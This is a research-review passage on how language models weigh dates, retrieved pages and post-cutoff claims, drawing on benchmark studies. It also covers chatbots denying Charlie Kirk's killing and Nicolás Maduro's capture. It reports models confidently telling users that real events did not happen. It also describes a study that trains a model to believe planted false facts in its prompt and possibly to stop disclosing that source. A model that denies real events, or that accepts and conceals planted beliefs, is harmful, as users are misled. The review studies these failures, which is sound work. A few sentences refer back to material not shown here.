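Date stamps help a model put two versions of a fact in order. To answer a question about a particular date, the model can discard passages that don't answer the question or that came after that date, then use the newest one left. It would use the October passage about Thường Tân for a question about October 2026, and the June passage about Lạc An, the right answer at the time, for a question about 15 June 2025.

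*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshPrompt, an early attempt to help models do this by putting search results into the prompt in order of date. According to Phan and Nguyen, FreshPrompt also gives the current date in the answers to its worked examples. The model then has both dates the rule requires, the target date and the date of each result.

The rule of preferring the newest source can still fail when every date is correct. A page's date is usually when somebody published or updated it, which may be long after the events it describes. An article from last week about a 2024 election is newer than a report from early 2026 on the winner's resignation, but it is a worse guide to who holds the office now.

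A date also cannot show that a passage is authentic. If a forger copies a genuine report and changes only one name, both versions carry the same date, so the date cannot distinguish them. A date can expose a careless forgery, such as a report dated before the event it describes, but a forger can easily add a plausible date.

A model can also lose track of the target date while it searches. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) introduced RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions with phrases such as "yesterday" or "past 7 days". Each question comes with a program that works out the dates, visits a website and extracts the answer, so the correct answer changes with the day of the test. The tested agents, models that run searches themselves, had the current time in their system prompt, but Phan and Nguyen report that they still drifted back to past dates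 they had retrieved.

A dated source can make an answer worse if the model replaces the correct current date it was given with the source's date. For example, an agent told that today is 7 October might search for yesterday's gold price and find a page dated 3 October. If it then treats 3 October as today, it will report the price for 2 October instead of 6 October.

### Why models fail after searching

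Hu and colleagues used 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections to study where search fails. For 113 of them, the prompt included an instruction to answer "as of" a given year and to interpret words like "current" and "latest" relative to it. The researchers did not test the same questions without this instruction, so its effect is unknown.

Searching helped every model, but the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the search. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly from memory and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool, but only 36.1% with results from DuckDuckGo, which was worse than without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6% with search.

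Most of the questions concern 2025, and GPT-5.4's stated cutoff is the end of August that year, so it could have learned some of the answers in training. These scores therefore measure more than whether the model accepts post-cutoff facts.

To diagnose a wrong answer, the researchers first checked whether the search had returned the necessary information. They then ran the model again with only the pages that contained the answer. If it still failed, they classified the error as one of interpretation. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back, and if it then failed, they classified the error as distraction. One wrong answer could involve both a failed search and a failure to use the right pages.

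Reading failures were more common than search problems. Among GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved interpretation or distraction, and 27.8% involved a bad query or missing results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Distraction was more common than misinterpretation. Human reviewers largely agreed with these diagnoses.

Like the models, the benchmark was sometimes out of date. When the researchers checked the answers that were marked wrong, they found that in some cases the reference answer was wrong instead. In 76% of those cases, the fact had changed since the reference answer was recorded.

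### Changing the date or the text

Live search results change too often for a controlled experiment, so Hu and colleagues also built a version with fixed documents. In earlier tests of this kind, nearly all the misleading documents were older than the correct ones, so a model could succeed just by choosing the newest document. The new test includes four kinds of misleading document, shown here for a question about who has won the Grammy for Album of the Year most often.

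| Misleading document | What makes it misleading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | The answer has since changed | Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied with four wins (true before February 2024) |
| Wrong scope | It answers a similar question | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists |
| Republished | An old page has a newer date | The same tie, now dated 2026 |
| Altered | A correct page has a different answer | John Hanes has six wins |

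A republished page keeps its original claims but has a false date. An altered page keeps its date but has a false claim, which a language model introduced by changing as little of a correct page as it could. A second check confirmed that the altered page supported the wrong answer.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from two of the three models tested. Every condition includes the pages with the right answer and roughly the same number of misleading documents, up to 20.

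| Documents supplied | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Only pages with the right answer | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages added | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated and wrong-scope pages added | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Republished and altered pages also in the mix | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

The prompt included an instruction to sort conflicting answers by date and choose the latest one that still applied. This is good advice when the other pages are merely outdated, and both models lost only about 6 points in that case. But when an old page has a new date, following the advice leads to the wrong answer.

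The republished and altered pages always appeared together, so we can't tell how much of the fall to 43.1% the false dates caused. A separate experiment gives a better estimate. Swapping the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while swapping the web domains of correct and untrustworthy pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

Date stamps therefore affect what these models accept. The loss from reversing the dates is larger than the 4 points that small models gained from dates in the Vietnamese test. The two tests used different models and questions, but a larger loss would make sense because a false date contradicts the text, while a correct one may repeat what the text already shows.

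Hu and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on surface signals such as dates and sources. This is a little harsh on the use of dates, because a reader with two conflicting pages and no other information should prefer the newer one, and would also fail when the dates were swapped. The more serious criticism is that the models missed evidence in the text that could have shown that the dates were false.

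The models show some of this ability when prompted to use it. The researchers told them to first select the documents that were relevant, reliable and not superseded, then answer from those alone. With web addresses visible, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen's from 43.1% to 59.0%. With the addresses hidden, both scored 43.1%, so the models still depended heavily on knowing where a document came from.

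Ranking the documents with a formula was no substitute. One method multiplied each document's relevance score by a weight for its age:

weight = 2^(−(days before the end of the target year / 365)²)

A document from the last day of the target year gets a weight of 1, one from a year earlier gets 1/2, and one from two years earlier gets 1/16. Changing only the date on the two-year-old document can therefore make its weight up to 16 times as large. When the republished and altered pages were present and their addresses were visible, this method scored 40.3% with GPT-5.4-mini and 36.8% with Qwen, below the scores for giving the models everything.

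Real misinformation could be harder to detect than these documents suggest. The republished and altered pages had addresses such as "totally-real-news.info", which give an attentive reader an obvious reason to doubt them. A convincing forgery would be more like the condition with no addresses.

### Finding the version that applied

The newest document is also the wrong choice when a question concerns the past. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested this with 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh, issued between 1969 and 2025. When a new notice changes a duty, the old rate still applies to goods that arrived before the change, so a model has to find out which notice was in force on the relevant date.

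The researchers had nine models answer questions from memory, with passages from a search, and with the full documents needed for the answer. When a question gave the date directly, GPT-5.2 gave the value in force on that date 46.4% of the time from memory, 66.7% with search, and 75.3% with the documents. When it had to work out the date from a phrase such as "three years later", it scored only 59.7% with the documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on these questions, at 68.0%.

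With search, GPT-5.2 scored only 32.4% on the "three years later" questions, possibly because the search tool matched passages by meaning and ignored time. These questions don't state the relevant date, so the tool could not use it to find passages.

In 116 further questions, the prompt included a confident statement based on the wrong version of a rule. Even with the correct clauses above this statement, no model scored more than 25.1%. With the full documents, the best score was 27.6%. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that a false statement can override official text in the same prompt.

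That is probably right, but the scores overstate how often it happened. Full credit also required the correct dates, so a model could reject the false statement and still fail. The researchers did not ask the same questions without the statement. The best evidence that the statement influenced answers is that Kimi-K2.5, which scored highest in both conditions, got 61–62% on other questions that gave a date and had no misleading statement.

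#### Accurate and altered statements

Another part of the benchmark comes closer to measuring how often models accept true and false statements. Models judged 498 statements about customs rules, some of which had been altered to include a wrong value, document or date. Sobhani and colleagues report accuracy on all the statements and on the altered ones separately. The percentages correspond to 257 altered and 241 accurate statements, from which one can calculate how many of each kind a model accepted.

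| Model | Documents | Accurate statements accepted | Altered statements accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 23% | 8% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Found by search | 71% | 4% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 25% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Found by search | 72% | 2% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | None | 21% | 33% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Found by search | 69% | 2% | 2.5 |

Without retrieved text, GPT-5.2 rejected 92% of the altered statements but also 77% of the accurate ones. With retrieved text, all three models accepted far more of the accurate statements and fewer of the altered ones.

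The improvement came from authentic official documents that directly contradicted the altered statements. No test of dates or cutoff reminders showed a similar improvement. The researchers chose models whose training cutoffs were later than all the documents, so the statements were not about post-cutoff facts. They also left the dates on the documents unchanged, so the gain could have come entirely from the text.

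### What the model believed before it searched

Whether a model accepts retrieved evidence may also depend on how firmly it already holds a view. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, first had seven models judge claims ten times each without evidence. They counted a model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then sorted the results into four states by whether the model was confident and whether its verdict was right.

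The researchers then gave the models evidence that disagreed with their answers on claims from existing fact-checking collections. When a model had been wrong, it received correct evidence, and when it had been right, it received misleading evidence that GPT-4o made by changing names or reversing the meaning of a genuine text. The table gives the results for four models in cases where they had been confident.

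| Model | Corrected a wrong verdict after correct evidence | Abandoned a right verdict after misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 70% |

Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-V3 followed correct evidence clearly more often than misleading evidence. DeepSeek-V3 changed 67% of its wrong verdicts when it had been uncertain, compared with 41% when it had been confident. These are older models, and the newest ones may do better.

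Sun and colleagues also collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, after the tested models' training cutoffs. They kept claims that models misjudged without evidence, then supplied text from the sources Wikipedia cites for each event. The models generally accepted evidence about new events more readily than they gave up confident mistakes about older ones.

This result is limited evidence about post-cutoff facts because every recent claim in the test was true. A model that accepted any claim with a supporting text would have got a perfect score on those claims. The researchers used misleading evidence only with the older claims, reasoning that a model should not hold on to an outdated view of recent events. The study therefore does not measure how often a model with an outdated belief would follow misleading evidence about something new.

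The results for older claims are an imperfect guide to how models handle false documents about events after their cutoff. With older claims, a model could use what it remembered to resist a false document, and it still often failed. It may have no such memory of a newer event, so it would have to find a reason for doubt in the document's content or source.

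## Denials of Charlie Kirk's killing and Nicolás Maduro's capture

Chatbots have sometimes told people that a major recent event never happened. In September 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told some participants in a psychology experiment that Charlie Kirk, a conservative American activist, had not been killed, even though its prompt contained a detailed account of the killing. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that US forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It had not been given an account of the capture, but it could have searched for one.

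### The prompt about Kirk

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a language model can weaken belief in conspiracy theories that are only days old. The first experiment followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second ran from 16 to 18 September 2025, about a week after a gunman killed Kirk at Utah Valley University.

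The second experiment had 1,982 participants, all US adults. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a debunking dialogue, in which Gemini spent at least five rounds trying to talk them out of conspiracy theories about the killing. A quarter read a list of facts about the killing, and the other quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Everyone rated their beliefs before and after. The main analysis covers the 1,042 participants whose written answers suggested some belief in a conspiracy.

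Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ended before Kirk's killing, so the researchers put the facts in its system prompt. The prompt opens with the goal of persuading users to give up conspiracy theories and misinformation about "the assassination of Charlie Kirk on September 10th 2025". It then states that a single rifle shot from a rooftop hit Kirk in the neck in front of roughly 3,000 people, and that he was pronounced dead soon after reaching hospital. It also includes the suspect's name, his arrest on 12 September, and the fact that the authorities had not revealed a motive.

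The prompt gives Gemini the date of the killing and a full account of it, but not the current date or a cutoff reminder. It also does not warn Gemini that the killing is newer than its training data. Gemini could have inferred that little time had passed, since the prompt describes the suspect as "currently" in a county jail. It could also search the web, but the prompt limited searches to verifying facts.

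### How often Gemini denied the killing

The researchers had a language model code every debunking transcript blind to find the denials. It flagged 37 dialogues in which Gemini claimed that Kirk was not dead or that nobody had killed him. Three came from participants whom a screen for automated respondents had already removed, which left 34.

Costello and colleagues do not state the total number of debunking dialogues, but half of 1,982 is 991. The 37 flagged dialogues are therefore about 3.7% of the total, and the remaining 34 about 3.4%. The researchers compared their automated coding of persuasion strategies with human readers' judgments, but they describe no such comparison for the denials, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

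In the other 96%, Gemini may still not have accepted that the killing happened. A model can argue as instructed while treating the situation as fictional, as Gemini 3 did when it edited Blair's newsletter.

Of the 34 dialogues containing denials, 27 were with people who did not believe a conspiracy theory. Denials occurred in about 6% of all debunking dialogues with these non-believers, compared with 1.3% (7 of 530) of those with believers. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It may come from the prompt, which instructed Gemini to make the strongest case it could against misinformation. When someone described the killing as the news had reported it, their account contained nothing false to argue against, so Gemini may have argued against the killing itself, which was newer than its training data. Reading the transcripts could test this conjecture.

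The missing date may also have contributed to the denials. If Gemini's responses assumed the present was near the end of its training data, 10 September 2025 would have seemed like a future date. Users of Gemini 2.5 had already seen it treat 2025 dates as errors. But every debunking dialogue used the same prompt, and most contained no denial, so the missing date alone can't explain the denials. Distrust of users doesn't fully explain them either, because the account of the killing came from the researchers' instructions.

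No prompt in the experiment included the current date, so the experiment does not show whether adding the date would have helped. Because denials were rare, researchers would need about 1,350 conversations with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the denial rate from 3.4% to 1.7%. They could run that many by having another model play the participants.

### What the check on the denials shows

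Costello and colleagues kept the 34 dialogues in their main analysis, because excluding them would have removed people from only one of the randomly assigned groups. When they repeated the analysis without these dialogues, no estimated effect changed by more than 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the effects of the debunking dialogue compared with the conversation about cats and dogs.

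| Rating, from 0 to 100 | All believers | Without the flagged dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own conspiracy theory | −7.48 | −7.56 |
| Belief in a cover-up | −7.46 | −7.50 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.64 | −7.52 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +5.13 | +5.19 |

The denials therefore did not distort the study's main finding, which is what the researchers wanted to know. The check says much less about harm to the people who received them. Since the main analysis covers only believers, excluding the flagged dialogues removed just 7 of the 530 people in the debunking group. Ignoring the statistical adjustments, the average moves by 0.12 points only if those seven differ from the rest by about 9 points:

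0.12 ÷ (7 / 530) ≈ 9

A difference of 9 points is larger than the whole effect of the dialogue. By the same arithmetic, the seven's confidence in their own theories fell about 6 points less than other believers' did, but their belief in hidden factors fell about 9 points more. With so few people, both differences could easily be due to chance. A denial could have cancelled most of a conversation's benefit while barely changing the averages.

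This check does not cover the other 27 people who received a denial, because they were not believers. The researchers also did not measure whether participants started to doubt that Kirk was dead, which is the most obvious possible harm. These participants were fairly well protected against that, because they already knew about the killing and the survey questions referred to it as a fact. Someone who has only heard a rumour and asks a chatbot to confirm it has less reason to reject a false answer.

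### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and news of the operation was easy to find that day. The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026), for example, carried Associated Press reports on it.

Within hours of the raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined the answers in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). ChatGPT responded "That didn't happen" and denied both an invasion and a capture. Perplexity, which advertises answers drawn from the live web, rejected the question's premise and suggested that any such reports came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of language models whom Wired had asked to explain the failures, adds in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude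 and Google did not make this mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months before the raid. Its only other information came from Wired's question and OpenAI's system prompt, which may or may not have included the date. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for systems with a training cutoff.

The Tow Center disagreed, because ChatGPT could have searched the web. When the center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the attack, ChatGPT this time searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the different answers to ChatGPT searching inconsistently.

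The argument against retraining is convincing, but two answers, one wrong and one right, are too few to show how inconsistent the system was. More coverage was also available by 5 January, and OpenAI could have changed the rules for searching. The Spanish newspaper report *La IA falla con Venezuela* (Levante-EMV, 2026) describes denials through most of the day and correct answers about 24 hours later.

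Levante-EMV also reports that users complained the AI had dismissed their screenshots of the news as fake. Gemini 3 had likewise dismissed Karpathy's articles as fake before he turned on its search tool.

### Why a chatbot might not search

Searching takes computing power and delays the answer, so companies do not have their chatbots search for every question. According to CJR, automated systems decide when to search, using signals from the question and its context. The companies do not disclose how these systems work, and the rules probably differ between services and change often. Such a system can skip a search even when the model's training data are not enough to answer the question.

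A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the service used less computation on the question, so its answer may have relied on old data.

This failure may be especially likely with surprising news. If the system that decides whether to search relies on old training data, a question about the capture of a sitting president could look like a trick or a mistake. The system would then skip the search when the model's memory is least useful. The companies' secrecy makes this hard to confirm, but Perplexity's fraud flag is consistent with it.

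A date in the system prompt might help even though it contains no news. If it shows that the model's cutoff was sixteen months ago, that gap is a good reason to search before denying anything. However, nobody tested this with the question about Maduro, and most models in the Vietnamese tests did not call a date tool unless told to.

CJR argues that when a company advertises live search, failing to search on a plain question about current events is a "product defect". It objects to Wired's advice that users should remember chatbots may be stuck in the past, because users cannot see or control whether a chatbot searches. Wired and the Tow Center disagree less about the cause of the error than this suggests. The training cutoff left ChatGPT with outdated information, and it did not run a search that could have corrected it.

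Neither explanation excuses the chatbots' confidence. A chatbot that has not searched can truthfully say that it has no information about recent months, whether or not the event happened. CJR calls Perplexity's answer "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This is too generous, since Perplexity also flatly denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him.

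### Supplied facts and available facts

Gemini denied Kirk's killing although its instructions described it in detail, so developers cannot assume that a model will always use the facts in its prompt. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture is easier to explain, because Wired's question was apparently the only indication of it that the model had. Developers could reduce such errors by requiring a search before the model denies any recent event, though this would slow responses and use more computation.

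The same requirement might have helped Gemini, since news reports would have confirmed the researchers' account. But Costello and colleagues do not report whether Gemini searched in the dialogues where it denied the killing. If it did not, it failed in much the same way as ChatGPT. If it did, requiring a search would not have been enough.

The Kirk experiment measured how often one model made the error with one prompt. The reports about Maduro show that the error occurred in widely used products, but not how often, because they come from a handful of questions and from users who had noticed something wrong.

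Neither case measures how often a model accepts fabrications. Gemini argued against participants' conspiracy theories because it was instructed to, so this does not show that it could tell true claims from false ones. The questions about Maduro all concerned a real event, so Claude and Google could have answered them correctly just by agreeing with every premise.

The capture was real, but many fabrications about it circulated. Dirga (2026), in *Maduro's capture in Venezuela unleashes flood of fake pictures and videos*, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) both describe AI-generated images of the event. A chatbot with good judgment would have confirmed the capture and rejected those images. Testers could also have asked the same chatbots, within the same hour and in the same words, about the capture of a president who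 was still in office.

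## False claims about events after the cutoff

Wired's question about Maduro concerned a real event. To tell good judgment from agreeableness, an experimenter also has to give models false claims about recent events. Three of the five studies described below did so, but none of the five tested the effect of supplying the date.

### What a date can establish

Suppose a user pastes in a report, dated 5 October 2026, that a prime minister has resigned, and the model's training data end in 2025. For a dated report, Bayes' rule takes this form:

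odds after seeing a dated report = prior odds × P(such a report if true) / P(such a report if false)

The date helps only if true claims carry such dates more often than false ones do. Anyone can type a date, and a person who invents news about this week will naturally use this week's. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In each row, the model initially gives the resignation a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4.

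| What the model sees | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance of seeing it if the claim is false | Ratio | Chance that the claim is true, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recent date that the user typed | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| A report on some website, which a trusted search service first recorded this week | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 45% |
| A report on a reliable newspaper's site, which the same service first recorded this week | 95% | 1% | 95 | 96% |

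In the second row, the search service confirms the correct date, but a false report published this week would also have a correct date. The service's record rules out only the deception of putting a new date on an old page, as in the search tests with republished documents. Most of the improvement in the third row comes from knowing who published the report.

Today's date in the system prompt is the same whether a claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Like a cutoff reminder, it can raise the prior odds of recent claims in general, which lowers c, but it does not raise d' because it does not help the model tell true claims from false ones.

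Without sources, a model can judge a claim about an event after its cutoff only by how likely such an event seemed before then and by how the claim is written.

### Early tests with news from after the cutoff

*A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) reports an early test in which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 rated 22,337 statements for truthfulness from 0 to 100. The statements came from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site whose journalists had already rated them. The model had no search results, and the paper gives its training cutoff as June 2021.

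The model gave 53% of the statements from after the cutoff a score of at least 80. The journalists rated 72% of the same statements "False" or "Pants on Fire", their two lowest categories. These shares add up to 125%, so at least 25% of the statements are in both groups. The model therefore gave a high score to at least a third of the statements that the journalists had rated lowest.

Li and colleagues attribute the leniency after the cutoff partly to missing knowledge. But the model was lenient in general. Across all years, it scored about 15,000 statements as more true than false, more than twice as many as the journalists did. PolitiFact had also started checking more false posts from social media in the later period. The model often accepted false claims about recent events, but we can't tell from this result how much of that the cutoff caused.

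Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, used a better-matched set of claims. They collected NBC News stories from 1 to 13 March 2024, after the cutoffs of the models they tested, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with believable errors. They kept 402 true stories and 402 false versions. Since each false story shares its topic and most of its words with a true one, a model cannot succeed just by labeling stories on certain subjects false.

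The prompt gave the date as 26 March 2024 and told the model that it had not seen the news it was judging. The model then rated each story's plausibility from 1 to 10. The table shows AUC, the probability that GPT-4o would rate a randomly chosen true story above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o had rewritten the false stories over several rounds, using a detector's objections to make them more convincing.

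| Sources given to GPT-4o | False stories from the first round | False stories from the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 48.8% |
| Articles from a collection of March 2024 news | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| Google search results | 93.1% | 86.1% |

Without sources, GPT-4o did little better than guess, even when given the right date and a warning that the news was new. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the test without the date, so the date may have helped slightly or not at all. Search raised the average rating of true stories from 7.8 to 9.3, but it also raised the ratings of false ones.

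One of the false stories changed the date of Iran's parliamentary election from Friday 1 March to Saturday 2 March and gave an invented cause for the country's 2022 protests. GPT-4o's explanation of its judgment, requested separately, mentioned that other articles gave the date as Friday. This contradiction barely affected the story's score, which was still 9.17 out of 10.

Chen and colleagues did not use ready-made false claims from fact-checking sites because models can spot recent ones without any information about the events. Without search, models were better at spotting PolitiFact's newer false claims than its older ones, and this trend continued past their training cutoffs. A much smaller model with far less knowledge showed the same trend. After reading some of the claims, the researchers concluded that the recent false ones were more sensational, so a model can do well on them by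 recognising exaggerated writing.

### Briefing a model on misinformation techniques

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to make use of these differences in writing. They catalogued the persuasion techniques in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined. From this they wrote a briefing that describes 13 groups of techniques, such as appeals to authority and fear, and explains how common each is and which tend to occur together. The full briefing also includes a reminder that a persuasive technique shows how someone communicates a claim, not whether it is true.

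The researchers tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini, whose training cutoff is October 2023. From 20 later events, they chose the eight that passed a check of the model's prior knowledge of the subject. For these events, they used GPT-4o to write 240 false claims and took 40 true claims from news outlets and official sources. They gave GPT-4o-mini one claim at a time, without a source. The article does not mention a current date in any of the briefings.

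The model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7, rather than judging it true or false, while playing the part of an American adult, using 50 profiles based on real survey answers. With no briefing, true claims averaged 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and false claims averaged 3.25. With the full briefing, the average rose to 4.69 for true claims and fell to 2.63 for false ones.

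The gap between the two averages grew from 0.77 to 2.06 points. The model's ranking of the claims also improved, with the AUC rising from 68% to 81%, which suggests that the gap didn't grow just because the model used more of the scale. If the ratings follow normal distributions, this AUC increase corresponds to a rise in d' from about 0.7 to 1.25.

The researchers also tested parts of the briefing separately. The techniques alone widened the gap to 1.61 points, and the reminder alone widened it to 1.00. Asking the model whether the claim was accurate "to the best of your knowledge" had no effect, which makes sense if the model had no relevant knowledge.

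Without the briefing, GPT-4o-mini distinguished false claims from true ones mostly on familiar subjects. Guo and colleagues prompted it to give the basis for each judgment. It cited general knowledge of the topic for 122 false claims, which it rated 1.27 points below the true ones. It gave no factual basis for 108 false claims, which it rated only 0.28 points below the true ones. The full briefing widened the gap for these 108 claims to 1.66 points.

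#### A reason to doubt true claims

Teaching a model about misinformation can also lower its ratings of true claims. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the techniques without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false claims did not fall. A test with only false claims could not have revealed this drop. On claims for which the model reported no factual basis, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims shrank from 0.88 to 0.44 points. Adding the reminder widened that gap to 1.96.

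The Gemini results are weaker evidence about post-cutoff facts. The researchers chose the events because they were new to GPT-4o-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Flash is a 2025 model, and its training data may have covered some of them. The researchers removed false claims on which Gemini reported having knowledge, but kept all 40 true claims in the comparison.

#### How far the improvement might extend

A language model wrote every false claim, while journalists and officials wrote the true ones. The briefing may have taught GPT-4o-mini to recognise GPT-4o's style of misinformation, and the model might miss a false claim written like a flat news agency report. Chen and colleagues' pairs of stories would be a harder test, because the true and false versions share most of their wording.

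Guo and colleagues tested the briefing against more persuasive fabrications. They gave GPT-4o the same catalogue of techniques and had it write 2,000 false claims about 20 events. The catalogue raised an unbriefed evaluator's average rating from 2.68 to at most 2.94. Briefing the evaluator lowered ratings by 0.60 on average, more than cancelling the increase. But the test had no true claims, so part of the drop could come from the evaluator becoming more suspicious of all claims. The unbriefed evaluator gave 3.13 to fact-checked misinformation that had circulated about the same events, so GPT-4o's inventions were easier to doubt.

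The statistics also make the main result look more certain than it is. The reported significance levels are extremely small because 50 simulated people agreed with one another, but all 50 were the same model judging the same 40 true claims about the same eight events. A different set of events could give a noticeably different improvement.

For comparison, the researchers ran the experiment on 749 American adults. The full briefing widened the participants' gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant, and by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics. Their belief in true claims stayed the same.

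### False facts stated in the prompt

Sometimes the developer supplies the false claim on purpose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* explores how to make a model accept such a claim. To test how a model behaves in a situation that does not exist, an experimenter may need the model to believe it is real. The usual method is to train the model on invented documents that treat the false fact as true, but each new fact requires another round of training.

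The researchers tried to train one model that would believe any fact written inside a special tag in its system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 10,280 false facts for this purpose, each with a true counterpart. The facts are of four kinds:

- Egregious facts contradict something almost everyone knows, such as that light travels slower than sound.
- Subtle facts are wrong in ways that an expert would notice.
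- Before-cutoff facts change a detail of a real event, such as the mass announced for the Higgs boson in 2012.
- After-cutoff facts describe invented events, such as physicists at CERN discovering a "chrono force" in March 2026.

For their main model, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 of the facts, always with the relevant fact in the tag. They then tested it on facts it had not trained on.

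#### Belief and repetition

A model can use a false fact without believing it, just as a person can answer a question about a novel. The researchers therefore had another language model check whether each response relied on the false fact and whether the answer or the reasoning named the prompt as its source. The belief rate is the share of responses that rely on the fact without attributing it to the prompt.

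The test questions require the model to do more than repeat the fact. One false fact is that Canada's capital is New York City and lies in the Himalayas. The model might then have to plan a visitor's itinerary for the capital's climate and altitude, or estimate its height above sea level. In other questions, the user assumes the truth, so a model that believes the false fact has to contradict the user.

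In one test with 80 false facts, the unmodified Qwen3-8B relied on the fact in 30% of its responses, but only 8% of all responses did so without mentioning the prompt. On a set of simple questions, the model's belief rate was 9%. Training on 100 facts raised that rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%.

#### Results for after-cutoff facts

The unmodified model's belief rate on the harder questions was near zero for all four kinds of fact. After training, the model drew inferences and made estimates from a tagged egregious, subtle or before-cutoff fact nearly as often as a model trained on that one fact. It did worse than such a model on after-cutoff facts in every test. After-cutoff facts were also among the hardest for it to maintain when a user twice insisted that they were wrong.

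The researchers explain that the model remembers nothing to support an invented event in 2026, so it attributes the fact to the prompt. Their measure counts that as a failure to believe, even though the model also remembers nothing that contradicts the event. A low belief rate therefore does not mean that the model rejected these facts.

A chatbot that reads the news should often answer by attributing a claim to its source. "According to the report you pasted, the prime minister has resigned" is useful whether or not the report is true, and it gives the user the content that a chatbot told to neither confirm nor deny the claim would withhold. But an evaluator has to decide whether such an answer counts as accepting the claim.

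When the researchers rewrote facts as news articles or policy documents, the trained Qwen3-8B's belief rate fell from 77% to about 40%, because the model cited documents more often than single sentences. After training, the larger Qwen3.6-27B relied on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt.

Further reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised belief rates, but the researchers warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt.

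#### The missing date

The prompts shown in the paper contain the tagged fact but no current date. One stated that Tom Hanks had retired from acting in February 2026 to run a pottery business. The trained model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this announcement, and it made up a name and a town for the business. When another question required the current year, the same model assumed it was 2023, even though it had treated an event from 2026 as a memory.

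Supplying today's date might have helped the model reject some of the false facts used in training. One describes a discovery on Jupiter in December 2026, two months from now, so a model given today's date could infer that nobody has made this discovery yet. The date would not help with the false fact about CERN, which is set in March 2026, because that month has already passed.

#### Whether true facts served as controls

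The belief rates cover only false facts, so they do not measure how readily the models accept true ones. The true counterparts might not fill this gap for facts after the cutoff. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, also wrote them, they are unlikely to describe real events from 2026.

The researchers compared true and false facts inside the model, using a method that translates its intermediate calculations into words. They counted how many of the ten most prominent words were ones like "false" or "wrong". In the unmodified model, the average count was 0.53 just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010. By this measure, training almost erased the difference. The averages combine all kinds of facts, so we can't tell from them whether the unmodified model reacted the same way to invented events from after its cutoff.

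In a separate check, the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to "real" instead of "fictional" when asked about 24 real things and 24 invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. The trained model gave "real" a probability of 0.96 for the real things and 0.12 for the invented ones, compared with 0.95 and 0.01 for the unmodified model. These questions had no tagged fact, so the training had made the model slightly more credulous in general. The invented things had no dates, but the same design would suit dated claims because it measures both doubt about real things and belief in invented ones.

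### Fabricated pages among search results

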